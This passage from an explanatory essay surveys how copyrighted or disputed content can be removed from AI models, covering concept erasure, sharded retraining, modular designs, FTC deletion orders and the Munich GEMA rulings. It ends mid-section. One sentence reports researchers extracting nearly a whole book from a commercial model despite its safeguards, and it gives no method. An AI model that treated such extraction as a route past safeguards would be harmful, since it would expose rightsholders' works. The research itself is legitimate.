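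sum of ‖Wc − W₀c′‖² over the erased concepts + sum of ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over the kept concepts

where c is the numerical form of a concept's name and c′ that of its substitute. The first sum makes "Mickey Mouse" produce what "cartoon" used to produce, for example, and the second holds the other concepts in place. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

W = (sum of W₀c′cᵀ over erased + sum of W₀ccᵀ over kept) × (sum of ccᵀ over both)⁻¹

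*SPEED* (2025) warns that replacing Mickey with a generic human figure may look like more thorough erasure but can damage the model's knowledge of other concepts.

UCE can erase many concepts in one calculation, but general image quality collapses when it erases too many. On a common measure of image quality where lower is better, Stable Diffusion scored 14.5 before editing, 15.1 after Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists, and 72.4 after they erased 500. Stable Diffusion can imitate more than 1,800 artists, so this method couldn't erase all of them without ruining image quality.

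### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Early tests of erasure mostly checked its effect on unrelated objects. In a test with ten kinds of object, the stronger version of ESD cut the share of pictures in which the erased object was recognisable from 78% to 13%, but the share for the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. ESD also sometimes erased only part of an object, removing the crosses from churches but leaving the churches. UCE did much better on the same objects, with 3% for the erased object and 80% for the others.

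However, a French horn and a garbage truck are easy to distinguish, and erasing a concept can damage similar ones. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for wine glasses from over 90% to below 50% with every method tested. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that erasing "cat" caused significant damage to similar animals, in a test that covered lynxes, tigers and panthers.

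Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, ran the tests closest to a real takedown request, on 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. After erasing Mickey Mouse, they asked for him by name, for "Disney's iconic mascot", and for Bugs Bunny. After erasing Mindy Kaling, they used prompts that included one for Kelly Kapoor, a character she played, and one for the actress Rashida Jones. A second AI model judged whether each picture showed what the prompt described. Their method, CRCE, extends ESD by having a language model list other descriptions to erase and similar concepts to keep. The table gives the percentage of pictures that matched their prompts, for descriptions and similar concepts that weren't in CRCE's training.

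| Method | Character, by name | Character, other descriptions | Other characters | Celebrity, by name | Celebrity, other descriptions | Other celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.3 | 30.1 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 17.9 | 93.2 |
| ESD | 3.3 | 7.7 | 71.2 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 68.4 |
| UCE | 1.2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| CRCE | 0.0 | 7.5 | 80.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 87.0 |

ESD stopped the model from drawing the named celebrity but also spoiled about a quarter of the pictures of other celebrities. CRCE reduced that loss to about 7%. The UCE row looks doubtful because it implies that erasing one character destroyed nearly all the others. That conflicts with UCE's original results and with *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts*, which found that UCE preserved unrelated concepts comparatively well. Different settings may explain the discrepancy.

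Other cartoon mice would be a harder test than Bugs Bunny, and the wine glasses suggest that erasing Mickey would damage them more. A provider could put Jerry from *Tom and Jerry* on the list of concepts to keep and, when erasing a celebrity, could do the same for relatives who share the surname. But it can't easily erase the later versions of Mickey while keeping the 1928 version, which is out of copyright in the United States, because users type the same name for both.

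### Newer image and video generators

Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and not all of the methods work on newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which removes noise on a different kind of schedule. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that older methods often fail on Stable Diffusion 3, the image generator Flux and the video generator OpenSora. Its replacement method balances erasing a concept against preserving the model's other abilities, and it outperformed earlier methods on both images and video.

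Some generators build a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes text, instead of using diffusion. *EAR* (2025) adapted ESD to one of these, Janus-Pro, but noted that such methods were still scarce. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE can work on any design with the right kind of cross-attention. MACE, which can erase up to 100 concepts at once, can't work on the piece-by-piece generators.

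In video, a face has to stay erased in every frame. *CleanVideo* (2026) notes that erasure can cause flicker and inconsistent motion, so it adjusts its intervention as the video develops. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, found that video models separate a concept from everything else only in certain layers, so their method first looks for those layers. The search that led to ROME was similar, but here choosing layers this way did make erasure more precise.

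*VideoEraser* (2025) can suppress objects, artistic styles and celebrities in video without training. But it steers the generation process and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Like an output filter, it suits a company that runs its own generator, but it can't protect a published model.

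## The case for retraining or withdrawing the model

Filters, unlearning and edits all keep a model that was trained on the disputed material, and some requesters object to that. Suppose the provider copied the songwriter's lyric from a pirate site. These requesters argue that if the copying was wrong, only a model that was never trained on the lyric is acceptable. The provider should therefore withdraw the old model, whether or not it trains a replacement.

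The case for retraining or withdrawing a model rests on fairness as much as on preventing leaks. A company that filters every word of a song lyric out of its model's output still keeps whatever the model learned from the lyric. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, made this point when the FTC required a photo app company to destroy models built on its users' pictures. It argued that letting the company keep using the models would be much like letting it keep the proceeds of misconduct.

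The case for retraining or withdrawing a model is strongest when most of the model's ability comes from the disputed material. For example, a face recognition model trained only on one app's photos gets nearly all of its ability from that app's users. Any single lyric contributes almost nothing to a chatbot, so destroying the chatbot over one song would cost the provider far more than it gained from using the song. Someone who represents the rightsholders of a whole pirated library has a much stronger case.

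Retraining doesn't take away everything a provider gained from using disputed material. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared three AI companies and found that final training runs accounted for less than half of what each spent on computing for research and development. A provider that has to repeat the final run still keeps what it learned from earlier experiments, including any that used the disputed material.

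### What a new training run costs

A retrained model will differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to the lyric, so the provider and the businesses that built products on the old model will have to repeat their tests.

Training itself is the main expense. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of chips and energy for the final training runs of 45 leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. These figures are rough because companies rarely publish their costs.

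Small models are much quicker to train than large ones. The Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in three days with 512 chips, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. In 2024, Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips.

If a training run costs $300 million, retraining to remove one song would cost 2,000 times the $150,000 that an American court can award for wilful infringement of one work. But if the provider removed 20,000 songs in the same run, roughly the number in the publishers' later claims against Anthropic, the cost would be $15,000 a song, half the usual maximum award of $30,000. Retraining therefore looks fairly reasonable for an industry, even though it looks absurd for one requester.

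Leaving the lyric out of the next scheduled model's training data would be cheaper still, but the songwriter would have to put up with the current model until then, unless the provider withdrew it early. Withdrawal does little once the weights have been published, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them.

### Retraining one part of the system

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) proposed a way to remove data without repeating all of the training. In this method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the provider randomly divides the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between them. To answer a question, the system runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If someone asks for an item's removal, the provider deletes it and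 retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

This is real removal. The item influenced only one of the 20 models, and the provider has replaced that one. (An outsider would still need some proof that the retraining took place.)

With 20 shards, one request means repeating 5% of the training. If 20 requests arrive together and each falls in a random shard, the chance that none falls in a given shard is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%. The provider therefore has to retrain about 64% of the system on average, or about 13 shards. With 60 requests, or three per shard, the figure is 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Handling requests one at a time takes more retraining, because 20 requests at 5% each add up to a complete retraining.

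Slicing reduces the computation a little further. The provider trains each model in stages, adding one slice of its shard at a time, and saves a copy before each stage. If the lyric is in slice 40 of 50, retraining can start from the copy saved before slice 40 was added. For a single request to a system with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, this lowers the average computation from 5% of a full retraining to about 3.4%.

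Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method on models that sort things into categories. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on these easy tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points.

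Large language models fit this scheme badly. They need a lot of data, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of it would all be much weaker, and the system would have to run all 20 for each token. Popular texts also end up in many shards. If a hit song appears on 100 pages scattered at random, a given shard has about a 0.6% chance of containing none of them, so removing the song would mean retraining practically the whole system. Research on SISA has largely used simpler models. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, still applies it to image classifiers.

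Bourtoule and colleagues showed on another set of pictures that starting every model from the same pretrained one recovers most of the lost accuracy. But the provider then can't remove anything the pretrained model learned, which in a chatbot would be nearly everything.

Another suggestion is to group the data that people are most likely to withdraw. For instance, a provider could keep all its licensed news together so that it would not have to change the rest of the model when the licence ends.

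### Models with removable parts

Several recent designs allow a collection of training data to be removed from a single language model by deleting the part trained on it. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on public text. For each of seven further collections, including news, creative writing and Reddit posts, they trained an extra module while keeping the public model frozen. A router chooses which modules to use for each token. Deleting a module removes everything the model learned from that collection, because no other part of the model trained on it.

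In a smaller version with three extra modules, the combined model averaged 47.8 across a range of tests, against 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, so separation reduced performance somewhat, but not hugely. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module from the full version, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else.

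This would suit a newspaper or record label that wants to withdraw a licence, but not an individual songwriter, because a model can't have a module for every song. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), which extends the approach to later stages of training, notes that the model grows with every module and that upgrading the shared base currently requires retraining all the modules.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made the removable parts far smaller. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its about 6 million articles as a separate source. In each layer, 500 neurons are active for every article. Another 8,000 form a pool, from which each article is assigned a fixed, random set of 100 based on its title. Details that appear in only one article tend to settle in that article's 100 neurons, because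 training on other articles keeps disrupting what the shared neurons learn.

Switching off an article's neurons made the model lose facts found only in that article but keep facts that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO, two common unlearning methods, instead damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) likewise found that removing a module gave results close to those of training without its data, in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

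The Wikipedia design would struggle with a hit song, because the lyrics appear on hundreds of fan pages and information repeated across many sources ends up in the shared neurons. The provider would have to recognise those pages as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that handling requests that don't match a source defined in advance is an unsolved problem.

Switching neurons off also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloaded the model could switch them back on. The provider could instead set the article's neurons to zero permanently, which the experiments did not test, but other articles depend on the same neurons. If each article uses 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, a hundred such removals would zero about 72% of the pool. Permanent removal might work with a much larger pool, but at this size it would soon damage everything else.

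### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have required companies to destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the order made Everalbum forfeit "the fruits of its deception". According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had destroyed the models and algorithms.

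This was a change of policy. The FTC had earlier let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on data they had allegedly collected from children unlawfully, as another law firm, Weil (2021), notes. After Everalbum, the FTC obtained similar deletion terms from WW (formerly Weight Watchers), the education platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. WW and its children's diet app, Kurbo, also paid $1.5 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the WW order covered models even though their use wasn't the real issue in the case.

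These orders are the best precedent for withdrawing a model, but none of the four concerned a general-purpose chatbot. All were settlements, so no judge had to decide at trial whether destruction was proportionate. Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require the destruction of a chatbot over a single unlawfully collected photograph, and a court might well be unwilling to order that.

The FTC has also become less keen on the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained open. Recent settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion.

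The OkCupid case led to model deletion even though the FTC hadn't accused the models' developer, Clarifai, of wrongdoing. OkCupid had given the face recognition company about three million users' photos in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. By then, nearly twelve years after the transfer, models of that age may not have been worth much.

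### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest copyright settlement over AI training did not require any change to the models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated ones was not, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, and the judge gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025).

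Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them within 30 days of final judgment, and certify this in writing. It may keep copies it scanned from printed books. The destruction clause doesn't mention trained models. The authors gave up their claims over past training on the listed books but kept any claims over the models' outputs. Anthropic got no licence for future training.

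Anthropic also states in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, there was no commercial model to destroy on this ground, and the settlement is little guide to what should happen when there is one. A Munich court, by contrast, has ordered OpenAI to stop storing certain lyrics in its models.

The payment is larger than the estimated cost of any training run in Poleg's chart, so the cost of retraining isn't a decisive objection for claims on this scale. Money also addresses the unfair gain directly, and the authors may prefer $3,000 a book to a new model trained without their books.

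Destroying files can even hurt creators. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* includes a warning that if a company deletes its datasets quickly, creators may find it harder to prove that it used their work. The provider also needs some record of a work, such as a set of fingerprints, to keep other copies out of the next model.

### A licensed model that draws Mickey Mouse

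The CommonCanvas family of image generators is a good test of whether retraining deserves to be called the gold standard. Its developers trained it on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse under certain conditions. The dataset was less than 3% of the size of LAION, the collection of web images it was meant to replace. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that people still rated the largest model's pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a model without unlicensed pictures.

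But the model still generates Disney's characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Mickey Mouse, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man that one version of CommonCanvas produced from prompts as simple as "Spider Man solo". The paper also reproduces a training picture of Mickey. People photograph him and license their photographs, but a photographer can't license Disney's rights in the character.

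Retraining reliably ends the influence of the items on a list, but a studio that objects to a character can't supply the full list. If the provider had found and left out every photograph of Mickey, the model would presumably draw him much less well, so it is fair to blame this failure on data cleaning rather than retraining. But the gold standard then depends on a search that nobody knows how to complete.

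Even a complete list wouldn't stop every output. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model retrained without an article still predicted some facts that appeared nowhere else in the training data, apparently by inferring them from related material. Shi and colleagues tested whether their models would reproduce documents from a mathematics collection when given the first 32 tokens and ten attempts. A model that had never seen the collection still produced a near-copy of 0.1% of the documents, because some openings largely determine the text that follows.

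### Finding every copy

*Opt-In Art* (2024) illustrates how hard the search is. The researchers wanted an image model that had seen no art, so they began with a collection containing only photographs. In a sample of 10,000, 315 contained artwork anyway, such as tapestries, logos and sculptures. The researchers filtered the collection by searching the captions for telltale words, then using software to score how closely each picture matched art-related terms. Afterwards, 72 in 10,000 still contained artwork. At that rate, a collection of ten million photographs would include about 72,000 that contain art.

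A lyric is easier to find because software can search for runs of its words, but the search misses the same things a word-matching filter does. As with unlearning, the provider can keep reviews and articles about the song and cut out the quoted lines, although a review can be hard to follow without them.

Older models are another source of copies. Developers often train new models partly on text that earlier ones generated, and if an earlier model memorised the lyric, that text may include it. Generated captions can also carry information over. Most of the CommonCanvas pictures lacked usable captions, so the researchers used another model to write them, and that model may have recognised Mickey from its own training. A provider that retrains to remove a work therefore has to search the generated material as well as what it collected from the web.

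## Does a model that memorised a work contain a copy of it?

An output filter fully resolves a copyright complaint about a memorised lyric only if the infringement happens when a user sees the lyric. But copyright also covers copies that nobody sees. Pirated novels in a warehouse infringe before anyone buys one, and a filter may likewise block access to an infringing copy without removing it. If the model's weights count as a copy of the lyric, the provider has to remove the lyric from the weights, stop using the model wherever the law treats it as a copy, or pay for a licence.

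### Nine lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced largely intact in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models hold learned patterns, not texts, and that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the answers.

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich rejected both arguments. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the judges were convinced that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a description of the token probabilities for memorised text as "often close to 100%". A model can recite a whole lyric reliably only if the probabilities are about that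 high.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner has opted out. The judges held that the exception doesn't cover a lyric that remains in the finished model, because it serves no further analysis.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, but it is much less clear how OpenAI should do so. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* reports that the court accepted that training data are hard to remove from a model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests internal guidelines, output filters, and licensing or retraining for future versions. But guidelines and filters would leave the lyrics in the weights, so on the court's reasoning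 the storage would still infringe.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) about GEMA's next case.

### Six melodies in Suno

Suno is an American company whose AI generates songs from a user's text. GEMA sued it over the music, but not the words, of five songs and the refrain of a sixth. The songs included "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht", whose lyrics had been among the nine in the OpenAI case. Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on all six.

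GEMA's staff and lawyers typed a song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s" into Suno, which returned a recording. The words came from the prompt, so the dispute was about where the melody came from. On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that it came from the model. The judges reasoned that a lyric influences where the stresses fall but doesn't dictate a tune, since a composer could set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song.

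Suno objected that GEMA had needed 338 attempts, 176 of them for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and had submitted only one output per song. The judges replied that repeating an unchanged prompt doesn't steer the model, because every run starts from the same probabilities.

Picking the best of 176 outputs makes a chance resemblance more likely, but hardly enough to matter for a long melody. Suppose the conventions of the genre give each of 30 notes a one-in-four chance of matching the original. A single attempt would match all 30 about once in a billion billion times, so 176 attempts barely help. Real notes aren't independent, and pop songs share many phrases, so this calculation understates the odds of a chance match, which favours GEMA. The evidence was stronger for some songs than others. The judges thought the copying in five songs so extensive that there was no doubt about it, but said only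 that the original elements of "Daddy Cool" were recognisable.

The judges listened to all the recordings in court and refused to appoint an expert, either on whether the songs sounded alike or on whether the model had stored them. It seems reasonable for judges to assess similarity by listening. Storage is a more technical question, and an appeal court may be less comfortable with their refusal to appoint an expert on it. But the judges noted that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

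Suno argued that its model's parameters had too little room for even 1% of the training data. The judges rightly called this irrelevant, because GEMA only had to show that the model had memorised these six works. The training set held millions of recordings, so even a tenth of 1% of it would be thousands of songs.

German law defines a reproduction broadly, as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with technical help. An MP3 file counts, even though it discards part of the sound. The judges in the Suno case also compared the model to a type of JPEG whose information is scattered throughout the file. Suno argued that no device exists for playing parameters, but the judges answered that Suno's own app, a screen and a simple prompt were enough.

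They added that the weights would be a copy even if extracting the music took special knowledge and full access to the parameters. By this reasoning, a filter doesn't solve the problem, because the model still contains a copy however well the app hides it.

### What Suno has to stop doing

The court made four separate orders. Suno may not copy the six works in the United States to train a music model. In Germany, it may not store them in such a model, offer the public a model that contains them, or reproduce and publicly perform the infringing outputs. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000 or, if Suno doesn't pay, up to six months' detention.

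The orders don't prescribe a technical method, so Suno would have to work out how to comply with each one. It can obey the training order by leaving the songs out of future models. An output filter would satisfy the order on outputs if it caught every output the order covers. It might also satisfy the order on offering the model, because the judges objected to Suno giving the public access to the songs, and a perfect filter would end that access. But it wouldn't satisfy the order on storage.

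Suno could satisfy the storage order by moving the model to servers outside Germany, without changing its weights. But people in Germany could still reach the songs through the app, so Suno would probably still be in breach of the orders on offering the model and on outputs. Unlearning would work only if it removed the melodies from the weights, since music that an expert could still recover from them would count as a copy. Suno could comply with all the orders by training a new model without the songs or by getting a licence from GEMA.

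Suno told the court after the hearing that it no longer kept any model weights on German servers. The judges disregarded this because it came too late, and said it wouldn't have been enough even if it had come in time. Under German law, a company that has infringed once is presumed likely to do so again unless it gives a formal undertaking to stop, with a penalty for breaking it. Suno hadn't given one. A provider that fixes its model after a complaint but gives no such undertaking therefore still risks an injunction in Germany.

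Suno also said that it had filters to stop users from entering copyrighted lyrics, and a takedown procedure for infringing outputs. GEMA replied that Suno had introduced these only after the lawsuit and that they did nothing about memorisation. There is some reason to doubt that the lyric filter is effective. The judgment cites a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno nonsense text that imitated the sounds and rhythm of a song's lyrics. The model was still especially good at producing music close to the original, and a filter that matches exact words would miss such a prompt.

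Suno's takedown procedure didn't give it the protection that a web host would have. The EU's Digital Services Act shields companies from some liability for what their users store, much as section 512 does in the United States, but the judges held that the outputs were Suno's own content because its model had determined what was in them.

### Time to comply and proportionality

The orders set no transition period. Under the judgment's terms, GEMA can enforce each of the four orders before the judgment becomes final by putting up €150,000 as security to compensate Suno if Suno wins on appeal. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* (2026) nevertheless described the judgment as not yet enforceable.

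The judges applied American law to the training themselves, and rejected Suno's fair use defence largely because its outputs were so similar to the originals. They weighed the burdens on each side most fully for the American training order, because American law leaves injunctions to the court's discretion. The balance clearly favoured GEMA. Suno had obtained the recordings by bypassing YouTube's barrier to downloading, and it could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, which GEMA was willing to grant. Other companies could still offer lawful music generators to the public.

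Technical difficulty didn't excuse Suno either. The judges said that the text and data mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works if the state of the art can't prevent memorisation. On this view, a provider that can't remove a song should have licensed it or left it out of the training data.

GEMA's willingness to license makes the orders much less drastic than they look. According to a European Audiovisual Observatory note on the OpenAI case, GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs and for what users do with the outputs. A ruling that the weights are a copy is probably most useful to a collecting society for negotiating higher fees.

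A songwriter who refused to license at any price could, in principle, stop a company from running a general-purpose chatbot on German servers over a single lyric. German copyright law lets an infringer pay instead of obeying an injunction that would cause disproportionate harm, but only if the infringer wasn't at fault. The Munich judges found Suno at least negligent. They pointed out that people in the field had known about memorisation since a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, so hardly any provider that trains a model now could claim to be blameless.

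GEMA didn't ask the court to have the models destroyed. German law allows the destruction of infringing copies unless it would be disproportionate, and American courts can order it too. If courts accept that weights are copies, a claimant may well ask for a model to be destroyed, and a court would then have to decide whether one song justifies that.

### Getty Images in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It kept its claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" in the country by someone who has reason to know that it is one.

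Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim, ruling that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" and never did (Press Gazette, 2025).

The Munich and London courts were considering different facts, so their rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges had found the songs in the models, whereas Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. The London ruling therefore leaves open what an English court would do if a claimant proved memorisation, which someone might be able to do. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and got near-copies of about a hundred. That is a tiny fraction, but a photographer whose picture was among them could argue, as Getty didn't,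 that the model contains a copy of it.

Getty argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the United Kingdom (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, according to Popple and Acton (2026). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but its scope is limited, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

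Even so, a win for Getty would have more drastic consequences for removal than either Munich judgment. If a model is an infringing copy because of how the company made it, it doesn't matter whether the weights still hold any of the photographs, and no filter, edit or unlearning method can change how it was made. Stability would need a licence or a new model trained without Getty's pictures, even if nobody could ever extract a picture from the old one.

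### The European court may not decide

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle this question for Germany and every other member state, but its first generative AI case may leave it open. *Like Company v Google* is a Hungarian publisher's case about Gemini, in which a court near Budapest asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the two training questions. According to the CJEU's summary of his advice, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) still examines the questions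 in case the Court wants to answer them, and discusses the trained model separately from the copying that happens during training. The Court doesn't have to follow the advice, but if it does, it won't rule on whether the weights are a copy.

The other two questions concern the chatbot's answers. Szpunar advised that fetching press articles live and reusing them in an answer can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances (Reuters, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026). On this view, a provider could be liable for text that its model never memorised, whatever the courts decide about weights.

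In the Suno case, the Munich judges refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice because they thought its case law was clear enough. The court hearing OpenAI's appeal could still refer it.

### How much of a book a model holds

The Munich approach requires evidence about each work, and measurements on books show why. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues went through books passage by passage, giving a model 50 tokens from each and using its probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly.

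With Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book each had at least an even chance of coming out word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13%. With Llama 1 65B, an older Meta model of similar size, the figure for the *Harry Potter* book was 4.4%. Most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books.

Whether an AI model contains a copy of a work depends on the model and the work, and a company's next model may hold much more of its training data than its last. A novelist can't rely on evidence about someone else's book, and a provider can't rebut her claim by showing that its model doesn't contain a typical book. This complicates class actions, because thousands of authors make the same claim together.

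The 42% also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. If they had counted passages with a 1% chance of appearing, the share would have been higher. A 1% chance is still strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that had never seen the passage would almost never produce the same 50 tokens in a row. But it's strange to call something a copy when the system would print it once in a hundred tries. The Munich judges nevertheless held that a reproduction doesn't have to be repeatable on demand, even though one melody had taken up to 176 attempts. Repeatability did matter to a separate claim, which GEMA lost, that Suno had made the songs available at times of the user's choosing.

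Anyone can make this kind of measurement on a model with published weights, because they can read off the probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) tested four commercial models. The researchers recovered nearly the whole of the first *Harry Potter* book from one model, despite the company's safeguards, but only a small part of it from another. The second model had not necessarily memorised less, since its safeguards may have been better. The results show that a closed model can hold most of a novel while ordinary users see no sign of it.

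### Drawing the line at the output

Andres Guadamuz, a specialist in internet law, found parts of the first Munich ruling's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing. He gave this first reaction in *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, on his blog TechnoLlama.

There is a good practical case for counting only outputs as copies. A court can compare an output with a song in a few minutes, but nobody can list everything a model has memorised. If memorised works make the weights a copy, a small German business that runs a downloaded model on its own server, perhaps only to sort invoices, may be storing hundreds of infringing copies with no way to find out which works are involved. An outputs-only rule would not cover that business's storage of the model, but it would still cover a chatbot that recites lyrics.

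In *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), which the Munich judges cite, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the model itself can be a copy. They reason that if a model produces a long text from a prompt that doesn't contain it, the text must already have been in the model. They reject the comparison with a video recorder, which can copy a film but contains none until somebody supplies one. They also reject the idea that a model holds only patterns, not works, because a pattern specific enough to generate a particular novel is a copy of that novel. On their account, a filter changes what the whole system does but not whether the model is a copy.

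A model that memorised a work does seem to contain a copy of it, since the *Harry Potter* results are very hard to explain otherwise. But that doesn't settle what a provider should have to do. The law already tolerates some copies that nobody reads, such as the ones a browser makes while loading a page, and legislators could tolerate memorised works in a closed model on condition that the provider keeps them from users.

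Published weights are harder to fit into a rule that counts only outputs as copies. A company that releases a model that holds a whole lyric has in effect given the lyric to everyone who downloads the file. Under such a rule, the songwriter has no claim against the company for the release, and would have to find each person who gets the model to output the lyric.

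## Does unlearning remove content or hide it?

Under the Munich court's reasoning, unlearning satisfies an order against storing a song only if the song is no longer in the weights, and the model's answers alone can't show that it is gone.

To test whether unlearning removed a lyric or only hid it, researchers change the unlearned model slightly and check whether the lyric returns. If it returns after a small, unrelated change, unlearning had only hidden it. Unlearning probably also only hid the lyric if the model relearns it far faster than a model that never saw it could learn it.

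Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Suppose the songwriter had put the brother in a green coat instead of a yellow one. If unlearning fully removed the line, the weights would come out the same either way, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the colour of the coat, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The definition covers only details that nobody could guess, so it applies to "yellow" but not to "at" in "left at seven". Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a large model, so the experiments look for indirect signs of it.

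### Rounding the weights

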